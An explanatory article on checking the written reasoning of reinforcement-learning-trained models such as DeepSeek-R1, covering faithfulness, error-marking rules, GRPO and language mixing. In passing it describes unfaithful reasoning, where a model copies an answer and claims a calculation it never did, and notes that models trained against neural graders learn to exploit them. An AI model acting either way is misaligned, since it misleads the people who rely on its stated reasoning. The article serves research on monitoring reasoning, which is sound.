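# Can people check the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning?

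## What does it mean to check a model's reasoning step by step?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Given a competition mathematics problem, it may write several pages in which it tries an approach, drops it, tries another and tests the result, followed by a short reply for the user. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. Often the reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, so the working doesn't have to make sense to a person to be rewarded.

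An engineer may need to check a model's reasoning to decide whether to rely on a result that is too hard to verify directly. A safety team may want to check whether a model got an acceptable result by unacceptable means. In both cases, a person or another program must go through the text and tell sound reasoning from unsound.

### The trace, the written solution and the summary

The reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought, is the model's working. The written solution is the explanation that the user receives afterwards. A written solution can present one clean derivation even when the trace contains five failed ones, and either text can contain a mistake that the other lacks.

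Traces are long. They run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) per problem, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cut traces into steps of about a sentence each. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged 456 steps per trace on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Users of the main commercial products can see at most a summary of the reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, explains that a different model writes the summary, that no setting returns the raw trace, and that many models return no thinking text unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and offers an optional summary, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement. One of Anthropic's examples asks for the greatest common divisor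 of 1071 and 462. The summary names Euclid's algorithm and gives three lines of division and the result, 21; the written solution then begins to explain the method from scratch. A reader who checks those lines is checking a second model's account of the trace, which may leave out a mistake that the trace contains or add a new one.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, returns the trace itself in a separate field beside the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. This difference affects which models researchers study. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied twelve open models and left out those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because only summaries of their reasoning were available.

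### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

The best documented case of reasoning shaped by outcome rewards is a pair of models that DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Fixed rules rewarded only correct answers and proper use of the markers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reasoning traces grew longer, and DeepSeek reported that they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

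R1 starts from the same base model, but DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, a stage called the cold start. Reinforcement learning came afterwards, with an added reward for keeping to one language and several further stages of training, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of the readable examples. For anyone checking R1's reasoning, it matters that DeepSeek's helpfulness reward scored only the final summary for the user, to interfere as little as possible with the underlying reasoning.

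### Readability, checkability and faithfulness

Readability is how easily a person can follow the text. Checkability is how reliably a reader can tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. Faithfulness is whether the reasoning trace reflects what determined the model's answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information from the question reaches the answer through the trace, and unfaithful when information also passes directly from the question to the answer.

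A trace can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose a model is asked how many primes are below 10,000, and a note earlier in the prompt gives the answer, 1,229. The model copies it and writes, "Counting the primes in each block of a thousand and adding the counts gives 1,229." Anyone can follow that sentence, but it doesn't list the counts for a reader to check, and the model never did the counting it describes.

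Suppose a model has memorised the answer to a puzzle and writes a trace of two hundred equations, without explanation, that happen to prove it. The derivation is checkable because a patient reader with a calculator can test every line and would catch a false one. But it is very hard to read, and the model did not use it to reach the answer.

Suppose a reasoning trace is in shorthand, half English and half Chinese, with most of the arithmetic missing, but deleting a fragment changes the model's answer. The trace is faithful because the answer depends on it, but a reader can neither follow it nor tell whether it is right.

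Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Roytburg and colleagues point out that "legibility" has several meanings. Some researchers use it to mean whether a person can follow the text, and others to mean how well a weak checker can catch bad answers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean readability, and scores it from 0 to 4. It separately scores "coverage", which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same output. Under these rules, a complete trace in the wrong language gets 0 for legibility but can still get 4 for coverage, and a confused trace that explores wrong paths can get full marks for legibility. DeepSeek-R1's legibility score of 99.2% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people can follow its reasoning. The grader was another language model,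 it scored only problems that R1 had answered correctly, and it did not deduct points for exploring wrong paths.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to observe, since nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. Researchers can, however, measure how much a given step changes the outcome. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut a trace off after each step, let the model finish it many times (usually 50), and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, first in the problem setup and later in the coordinates of a point. The two remarks read almost alike, but the first had no effect on the chance of reaching the original answer, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that judged the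 steps from their text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best attainable score. A reader can therefore understand every sentence of a trace without knowing which ones affected the answer.

### What a checker does at each step

Checking a step begins with its premises, the earlier statements that it relies on. Under the standard in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a reader who has the premises should be able to verify the step fully. In the procedure of *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025), premises may come only from the question or from earlier steps, so that no step can support itself. Lee and colleagues found that a step connects to only 1.3 to 2.0 earlier steps on average. Each judgement is therefore small, and most of the work is in making hundreds of them and finding premises that may be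 pages back.

Next the checker decides whether the step follows. Some steps need support from knowledge of the world, some need only follow from earlier steps, and some need both, a division from *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024). Often a step relies on a seemingly obvious premise that was left unwritten, such as the fact that a father is a parent, an example from *VeriCoT* (2025). The checker has to supply the missing premise, then decide whether it is true and whether it is enough for the step to follow.

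Finally, the checker has to account for backtracking by noting whether the model later withdraws the step. This comes up often in reasoning models. Lee and colleagues counted about 19 places per trace where the model re-examined a recent step, and about six more where it re-examined a finished answer.

Researchers disagree about how to mark a step that the model later withdraws. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count it as an error when a model properly tries an approach and then abandons it, but does count a false claim made along the way, even if the model later drops it. The checking instructions in *OPV* (2025) count a step as correct if the model later corrects it. Checkers also need a rule for steps that come after a mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) marks such a step wrong if it builds on the mistake and right if it repairs the mistake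 or starts afresh.

### A short trace, checked line by line

Suppose the pupils at a school are numbered from 1 to 100. Every pupil whose number is divisible by 3 or 5 goes on a trip, in minibuses that seat 12. How many minibuses does the school need?

| | Line of the trace | Rests on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 100 there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. | The question | Correct |
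| 2 | So 33 + 20 = 53 pupils go. | Line 1 | Sum correct, claim false; line 3 withdraws the claim |
| 3 | Wait, that counts number 15 twice, so 53 is too many. | The question, line 2 | Correct |
| 4 | The numbers I counted twice are the multiples of 15. | Line 1 and an unstated fact | Correct |
| 5 | There are 7 multiples of 15 up to 100. | Arithmetic | False: there are 6 |
| 6 | So 53 − 7 = 46 pupils go. | Lines 2, 4 and 5 | Follows, but from a false premise; 47 go |
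| 7 | 46 ÷ 12 is about 3.8, so the school needs 4 minibuses. | The question, line 6 | Follows, and 4 is the right answer |

Only part of line 2 is withdrawn. The claim that 53 pupils travel no longer holds after line 3, but the sum 33 + 20 = 53 is correct, and line 6 uses it again. A checker who crosses out all of line 2 will wrongly object to line 6.

Line 4 leaves an inference unstated. A number divisible by both 3 and 5 is divisible by 15 because 3 and 5 have no common factor greater than 1. The same shortcut would fail for 4 and 6, because the numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 12, not 24. A reader who doesn't see why the step works for 3 and 5 may raise a false alarm, which means reporting an error in correct reasoning.

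The real error is a miscount in line 5, which lines 6 and 7 inherit. But which lines count as errors depends on the rule. The first error is line 2 by the standard of Yeadon and colleagues, because that line states something false, but line 5 by the standard of *OPV*. Line 6 follows validly from what precedes it, so *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* classes it as correct, while the rule in *Beyond the First Error* makes it wrong. Equally careful readers in two studies can therefore record different errors in the same trace, so the studies' error counts are comparable only where their rules match.

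### Three tasks that studies often blur

The result of checking the minibus trace also depends on what the checker has to judge. The final answer is right, but the argument as a whole is unsound because it rests on a false count, and the faulty step is line 5 (or line 2). The correct answer was partly luck, since with 23 seats in each minibus the same slip would have given two minibuses instead of the three needed.

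Which task matters depends on the purpose of the check. Someone who only wants to hire minibuses needs to know whether the answer is correct. Someone who wants to reuse the method needs to know whether the argument holds, and someone who wants to repair the argument needs to know which step is wrong.

The tasks differ in difficulty too. Yeadon and colleagues asked six annotators to mark the same 18 solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed 43% of the time on exactly which step contained the first error, or 64% if a difference of one step counted as agreement. The models had written these solutions in numbered steps, on request, so they were tidier than a raw trace. Finding the error among several hundred unnumbered sentences is unlikely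 to be easier.

In the full set of 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 reached the right answer with an error in the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues calculated the balanced accuracy of a checker that reads no reasoning and objects only when the final answer differs from the answer key. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions a checker catches and the share of sound ones it passes. This checker scores 0.888, where guessing would score 0.5, yet it misses all 24 right answers with flawed reasoning and can never identify which step is wrong. A high score for "error detection" may therefore reflect only a comparison of answers, unless a study reports such cases separately.

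The opposite mistake is to assume that every faulty step makes the final answer wrong. Lee and colleagues used a language model to identify wrong steps in the mathematics and science traces of three reasoning models, then traced what became of those errors. Of the erroneous steps, 79.6% were never used in a final answer, many of them because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% were used in reaching a right answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) gives an example of a harmless error, in which a model computed 26,047 instead of 25,913, but the next operation took the smaller of −69 and a large number calculated from that figure, so the result was −69 either way.

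Of the 24 right answers with flawed reasoning in the physics set, only two depended on a failure in the main argument. Part of one question asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model argued that an amplitude decreases, and answered "down". The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass, but the model had argued about the wrong quantity.

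## Why does training on right answers make reasoning long and disordered?

R1-Zero's rewards did not depend on whether a person could follow its reasoning, which explains why training does little to remove disorder. It does not explain why traces grow longer, because a reward that ignores form does not favour long traces over short ones. Some of the growth is probably useful, since extra reasoning can help with hard problems. Some comes from habits the base model already had, and researchers dispute how much comes from a flaw in the training algorithm.

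### How the reward reaches the text

R1-Zero's training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts at a question with one another. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes it, the model first writes 16 attempts at each question, and a program grades them. The grading rule for mathematics appears in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. An attempt gets 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how the attempt did compared with the rest of its group:

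$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, G is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how far one update can shift an attempt's probability, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting far from an earlier copy of itself. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 of these steps with 32 questions in each, for a total of about five million graded attempts.

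Suppose the group has only four attempts, and two of them are right.

| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tidy derivation in ten lines | Right | 1 | +1 |
| Three pages that drop two approaches, repeat a check four times and skip half the algebra | Right | 1 | +1 |
| A clear derivation with a slip in the last line | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| A confused start followed by a guess | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

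The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. GRPO therefore reinforces the tidy correct trace and the garbled correct one equally. If all four attempts use the markers, the reward for using them raises every attempt's total by the same amount without changing the advantages.

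Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as Liu, Chen and colleagues explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Training therefore makes the garbled attempt's two dead ends more likely, along with the steps that produced its answer, and makes the third attempt's clear lines less likely, along with its slip. It discourages disorder only to the extent that disorder leads to wrong answers. The minibus trace above would get full reward because it arrived at four minibuses, even though it miscounted the multiples of 15.

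DeepSeek also chose tasks that a program could grade. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine. A proof consists of its reasoning, so this removed the part of mathematics where the reward would have had to depend on the reasoning. The training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, on which a blind guess gets full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. DeepSeek decided against using another neural network to grade the reasoning because models tend to learn to exploit such graders during long training. OpenAI found that solutions became harder to check when it trained a model for correctness alone.

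### What changed in R1-Zero during training

To see how R1-Zero's responses changed as they grew longer, DeepSeek asked three people to make a list of reflective words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold, according to DeepSeek's supplement. This is a crude measure of reflection, because longer responses raise the count even if their style stays the same, and "but" and "however" are common in any prose.

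The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But at step 8,200, at about the time of the surge, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The new limit may therefore account for part of the surge.

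In one well-known response, an intermediate version of R1-Zero was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides, reached a fourth-degree equation, and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" before starting again from the original equation. A reader has to work out which parts of the first attempt still hold.

After its reasoning trace, R1-Zero gave users only the final answer, which was all that the reward required.

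DeepSeek called R1-Zero's traces hard to read, but its harshest description, in the supplement, is of an intermediate version of R1. That model's output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" after DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, and collected about 600,000 reasoning samples for the next stage. In describing this filtering and R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doesn't say how many traces were unreadable. The evidence for the best-known case of disordered reasoning is therefore DeepSeek's description and a handful of examples.

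### Where the extra length comes from

Longer reasoning probably helps with hard problems. R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, rose from about 55% to about 90% during training. On the three easiest levels, it quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. Length and accuracy rose together, as one would expect if the model needed more text to try different approaches, but that alone doesn't show that the extra text caused the improvement.

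The habit of stopping to reconsider was present before reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, it already wrote remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero wrote such remarks more often, but responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate. The base model may have picked up the habit from web pages used in pretraining. DeepSeek's supplement acknowledges that some of these pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model had seen a significant amount of reasoning text. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model sometimes writes, and the base model already interrupted itself this way.

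DeepSeek's choice of algorithm, GRPO, may also have let responses grow longer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older and widely used method, typically penalises the model at every token for drifting from the earlier model, so the penalty adds up over a long response. DeepSeek notes that this may implicitly penalise length and stop responses from growing. GRPO applies the penalty at a different point in the calculation.

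A more contentious explanation is that GRPO favours long wrong answers over short ones. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, the algorithm divides each attempt's contribution by its length. Suppose two wrong attempts, of 500 and 5,000 tokens, both have an advantage of −1. Each token in the short attempt gets a penalty of 1/500, or 0.002, while each token in the long one gets 1/5,000, or 0.0002. The model therefore learns to avoid the short attempt more strongly. When both attempts are right, the shorter one is reinforced more strongly. Over time, this should make right answers shorter and wrong answers longer.

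Liu and colleagues removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, then trained a small model with ordinary GRPO and with the corrected method. Responses grew longer under both methods as the rewards improved. Under ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, while the corrected method limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers with no loss of accuracy. The flaw therefore explains only part of the growth in that experiment. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that, under a simpler training method, a model trained on both right and wrong attempts wrote longer responses than one trained only on right ones.

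It is less clear how far this applies to R1-Zero. DeepSeek's published formula doesn't divide by length, but its code might, since Liu and colleagues found that division in five open-source implementations of PPO, whose published formula also lacks it. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because right and wrong attempts influence each training step about equally. In GSPO, a related algorithm, right attempts dominate each step, and responses tend to get shorter. The choice of algorithm can therefore change the length of a trace even when the reward is the same.

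### What a wandering trace contains

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied the structure of these traces most closely, in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. They annotated 400 of R1's traces, using GPT-4o to apply their scheme and inspecting the results themselves. In a typical trace, the model first restates the problem. It then breaks the problem down and reaches a first answer in the "bloom cycle", which is usually the longest part. In the "reconstruction cycles" that follow, it reconsiders its work, often starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively". The trace ends with a short statement of confidence and a final answer.

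The opening and ending of a trace stayed about the same length across all four kinds of task that Marjanović and colleagues studied, and most of the variation in length came from the reconstruction cycles. Many of these cycles add nothing new. In one trace, R1 had to add up the fabric for a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. It found the answer, 3, almost at once, then went back over the phrase "half that much" three times, considered whether it might mean half of something else, and got 3 each time. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination.

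A harder problem was to count the ways eight people can sit around a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. R1 treated the trio as a single block and got 720, which is correct. In its second reconstruction cycle, it instead fixed Pierre's seat, placed Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, and got 240. It was still comparing approaches in the thirteenth cycle, abandoned an unfinished formula in the eighteenth, and got 480 in the twentieth.

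The 240 counts only the arrangements with Pierre in the middle of the trio. He could also sit at either end, and each of the three positions allows 240 arrangements, which makes 720. The mistake is simple once found, but a person checking the trace sees the right answer early, followed by pages of argument against it. The trace doesn't resolve the disagreement, so the checker has to work out which answer is correct.

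Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 repeated five-word sequences more often, and used a less varied vocabulary, on harder MATH problems. This is bad for checking, because readers most need help from the text on hard problems.

R1's traces do not come from reinforcement learning alone. For the cold start, DeepSeek had people and then a language model rewrite R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, and it preferred examples that included reflection and verification. DeepSeek warns in its supplement that R1's vivid patterns of reasoning "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1's "Hmm" and "Wait" may come more from those examples than from the reward. In a preliminary look at two later families of open models, Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasoned much as R1 does, while OpenAI's gpt-oss followed a very different pattern, so the cycles are not inevitable.

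### Do wandering traces do worse?

Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's wrong traces were longer on average than its right ones on three sets of mathematics problems. When they sorted 50 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems by length, accuracy on many problems rose with length up to a point and then fell. Multiplication showed a similar pattern. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with more than twelve, whatever the length of the trace. With numbers in between, moderately long traces did best and very long ones did considerably worse.

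A long trace may simply be a sign that the question is hard. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, dealt with this by comparing attempts at the same question. They generated 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, on 300 mathematics problems and 198 science problems. For every trace they measured three things:

- its length
- the share of the text that reviewed earlier material instead of moving the solution forward
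- the share of steps that belonged to abandoned branches.

For most models, shorter traces were more accurate, and so were traces with less review, though in mathematics Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were more accurate when it reviewed more. The most consistent result was that attempts with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more likely to be right, which held for all ten models in both subjects. When Feng and colleagues generated 64 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, accuracy was roughly 5 to 13 percentage points higher than with a random pick.

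They then tested whether abandoned branches cause wrong answers or only occur alongside them. They took 80 wrong traces from R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120B, and cut each one off just after a failed branch. They had the model continue each trace eight times with the branch left in, eight times with it deleted, and eight times with a short summary in its place. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

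| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch helped in every case, so a model is evidently still influenced by what it wrote before, even after it announces a fresh start. Summarizing the branch worked nearly as well as deleting it in three of the four rows, so the model could usually keep a record of what it had tried without the harm. But the experiment covers only traces that ended in a wrong answer, and failed branches may have been harmless or even useful in traces that succeeded.

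This result qualifies the earlier finding by Lee and colleagues that about four in five wrong steps play no part in a final answer. Lee and colleagues tracked which steps later steps explicitly relied on. Feng and colleagues measured what happens when the text is removed, and found that an abandoned branch can still change what the model writes next. A reader can usually skip abandoned branches when checking whether the final argument holds, but not when trying to find out why the model went wrong.

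### Which habits training amplifies

If training selected for good reasoning, the habits it makes more common should be the ones that accompany right answers. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, using 15,282 traces from 15 open models. They compared reasoning models with ordinary models, from the same family where possible. Three habits were much more common in the reasoning models. Depending on the benchmark, self-correction appeared in about 21–55% of their responses, against 3–15% for the ordinary models. The ranges were 22–52% against 4–18% for weighing alternatives, and 25–85% against 4–28% for expressing doubt.

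Nyandwi and colleagues then calculated each habit's "lift", the accuracy of traces that show the habit minus the accuracy of traces that don't. For text-only models, the lift was −13.9 percentage points for expressing doubt, +1.0 for weighing alternatives and +12.4 for self-correction. The habits with the highest lift were ones that reasoning models show about as often as ordinary models do. Traces whose confidence matched the strength of their reasoning were right 99.6% of the time, and the others 20.0%.

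That last gap is suspiciously large. GPT-4o was given the correct answers when it labelled the traces, which may have made it more likely to label the model's confidence as justified when the answer was right. It gave this label to only 3.4% of lucky guesses, meaning right answers with wrong reasoning. That is some evidence against such a bias, but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses. The low score for expressing doubt is easier to believe, because doubt is visible in the words. Models also express more doubt when a question is hard, which is a simple explanation for the low score.

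Nyandwi and colleagues controlled for difficulty by having a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempt each of 250 problems eight times and comparing attempts at the same problem. Accuracy was almost the same whether or not the model expressed doubt. It was about 5 points higher when the model weighed alternatives and about 27 points higher when it corrected itself. The difference for self-correction was much larger than in the pooled results. So training does amplify one habit, expressing doubt, that has little to do with being right, but self-correction is associated with right answers.

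These habits don't always begin with reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo-3, an open model, after fine-tuning on examples but before any reinforcement learning. The version being trained to become a reasoning model corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary version. A developer can pass on the style by training a new model to imitate existing traces full of self-corrections.

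Hesitation in a trace is therefore a poor guide to where the errors are. "Wait" may come before the correction of a real mistake, a fourth check of a settled point, or a doubt about a correct result.

### Is backtracking useful search?

Many researchers see backtracking as the reason these models work. Roytburg and colleagues define it as dropping or correcting an idea, a calculation or an approach and adopting a new one. People do this when they solve hard problems, and a model that can't do it is stuck with its first idea.

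*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) gives good evidence for this view. It compared small models before and after reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already tended to backtrack and check its work, improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B, which lacked these habits. Backtracking and verification mattered most on Countdown, a number puzzle. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) also reports that models with backtracking can discover new strategies when trained with GRPO, while models without it show limited or mixed gains.

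Backtracking appears even in models that don't write their reasoning down, so it can't be merely a habit of wording. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer such models favoured as they reasoned through internal steps. In 32% of cases the model settled on one answer and later switched to another, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher. In 72% of switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option that most resembled the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. Only 52% of the switches ended at the right answer.

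Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that self-correction matters most after something has gone wrong, which fits much of the evidence on both sides. Among traces with at least one detected failure, those with self-correction recovered 39 percentage points more often. A trace with many corrections has therefore often had many mistakes, which lower its chances of reaching the right answer, even though each correction may raise them again. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of traces that contained a failure, and ordinary models in 17.8%. This advantage depends on the task. On a test of logical argument where quick recognition works well, ordinary models recovered more often, 24.5% of the time against 11.1%.

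Much of the checking in a trace happens when there is no mistake to correct. *First Try Matters* (2025) located the first point in each trace where the model proposed an answer, and measured the text after it. That text took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the problem set, and improved accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. Models also wrote more of it on easy problems than on hard ones. Superfluous checks don't lower an outcome reward as long as the answer stays right, so training on that reward doesn't discourage them.

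The timing of backtracking also seems to matter. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 traces in which Qwen3-8B attempted 60 AIME problems, and scored each line for how seriously it reversed earlier work. At a moderate threshold, 98–99% of wrong traces for the 2024 problems contained at least one reversal, but 77–80% of correct ones did too, so backtracking alone does not show that a trace is wrong. Correct traces tended to reach their first reversal sooner, after about 2,500 words, compared with 3,500 in wrong ones.

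Correct and wrong traces differed more clearly later on. Rezazadeh and Davoodi grouped reversals within 500 words of one another into bursts. At a slightly lower threshold, correct traces for the 2024 problems had just under two bursts on average, and wrong ones had nearly five. In the last twentieth of a trace, a line was about five times as likely to reverse something if the trace ended in a wrong answer. The same broad pattern held in 11 other combinations of model and problem set. These averages combine easy and hard problems, so difficulty may explain some of the gap. The result also fits poorly with the finding by Feng and colleagues that the depth of the first failed step had little or no relation to accuracy.

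A late burst can still contain good reasoning. In one of these traces, Qwen3-8B wrote that an equation had no solution, then that a theorem guaranteed one, so it must have made a mistake when expanding (2 + 17t)⁴ + 1. It had indeed dropped the final + 1, which left −16 where −17 belonged. A reader who dismissed the passage as dithering would have missed the most useful lines for finding the error. The trace still ended with the wrong answer, 134 instead of 110.

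## Why do traces mix languages, and what does holding them to one language cost?

Some of R1-Zero's traces combine English and Chinese, so a reader who knows only one of these languages can't follow every step. A trace mixes languages if it contains words from a language other than the question's. This can be a single word or the entire trace, such as an English trace for a French question.

The final answer doesn't show whether a model reasoned in the language the user requested. The model can get the answer right either way, so *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measures the language of the trace, the language of the answer and accuracy separately.

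### Where the mixing comes from

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero may mix languages because its base model learned mostly from Chinese and English text. Mixing also appeared late in R1's training, particularly when the questions came in several languages.

Other models also fall back on English and Chinese. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a distilled version of R1, a smaller 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output. The model reasoned in English about 97% of the time when given AIME problems in French and told to think in French. When given the problems in Japanese and told to think in Japanese, it reasoned in Chinese 80% of the time and in Japanese only 9%. It may have learned this tendency from R1's traces, so these results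 don't independently support DeepSeek's explanation.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Collapse*, give better evidence of how reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. They used GRPO to train small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, translated into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B solved 80.2% of the test problems in English but only 53.8% in Ukrainian. Attempts that slipped into English were therefore more likely to be right, and GRPO made them more common. English rapidly displaced Ukrainian between steps 100 and 250. By the end of training, the share of Ukrainian words in the traces had fallen from 98% to 0.3%, while accuracy on the Ukrainian problems had risen to 70.9%.

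The same model's share of Korean words fell by 8 percentage points, and its share of Chinese words by just over 1. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies imbalances from pretraining, so that models are more likely to stop using a language if less of their pretraining data was in it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-2.5-1.5B still wrote 99.3% of its words in Ukrainian after the same training. Its accuracy also rose much less, by 4.9 points compared with Llama's 17.1.

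Harder problems also made Qwen switch languages. After 1,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K alone, 88.0% of its words on MATH-500 problems were Korean. After 2,000 steps on a mixture that included harder problems, 2.1% were, and accuracy had risen from 25.7% to 46.7%. The second run was twice as long, so harder problems may not explain the whole change.

Mixing may also reflect how a model processes a question internally. Researchers compared traces in 15 languages and found that the writing systems in a trace matched those in the model's internal representations. If a model works partly in Chinese, a trace that switches to Chinese may reflect its processing better than one that training has confined to English. But this match does not prove that the internal processing causes the switch.

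### How the language consistency reward works

DeepSeek tried to stop the mixing in R1 by adding a language consistency reward, which is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

*DeepSeek-R1* reports adding this number directly to the rest of the reward. Suppose a model makes four attempts at an English question, each with a 1,000-word trace. Two traces are entirely in English, and the other two contain 300 Chinese words each.

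| Attempt | Answer reward | Language reward | Total | Advantage from answer reward alone | Advantage from total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all English | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1 | +1.25 |
| Right, part Chinese | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | +1 | +0.67 |
| Wrong, all English | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Wrong, part Chinese | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1 | −1.25 |

With the language reward, GRPO still reinforces both right attempts, but it reinforces the English one almost twice as strongly.

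The effect is larger on easy questions. If all four attempts are right, they get the same answer reward, so none has an advantage over the others in GRPO. With the language reward, the English attempts score 2.0 and the mixed ones 1.7. The standard deviation is only 0.15, so GRPO's division by it turns this small gap into advantages of +1 and −1. The model learns to avoid a correct mixed trace as strongly as it would avoid a wrong answer under the answer reward alone. This is one way the language reward could reduce accuracy.

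The reward also doesn't depend on which words are in the wrong language. A 1,000-word trace still scores 0.99 if its decisive step is written in ten words of Chinese.

### DeepSeek's test of the reward

DeepSeek tested the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model than R1, by training it with and without the reward. DeepSeek chose this model because it had learned from the same cold-start data as R1 and also mixed languages during reinforcement learning.

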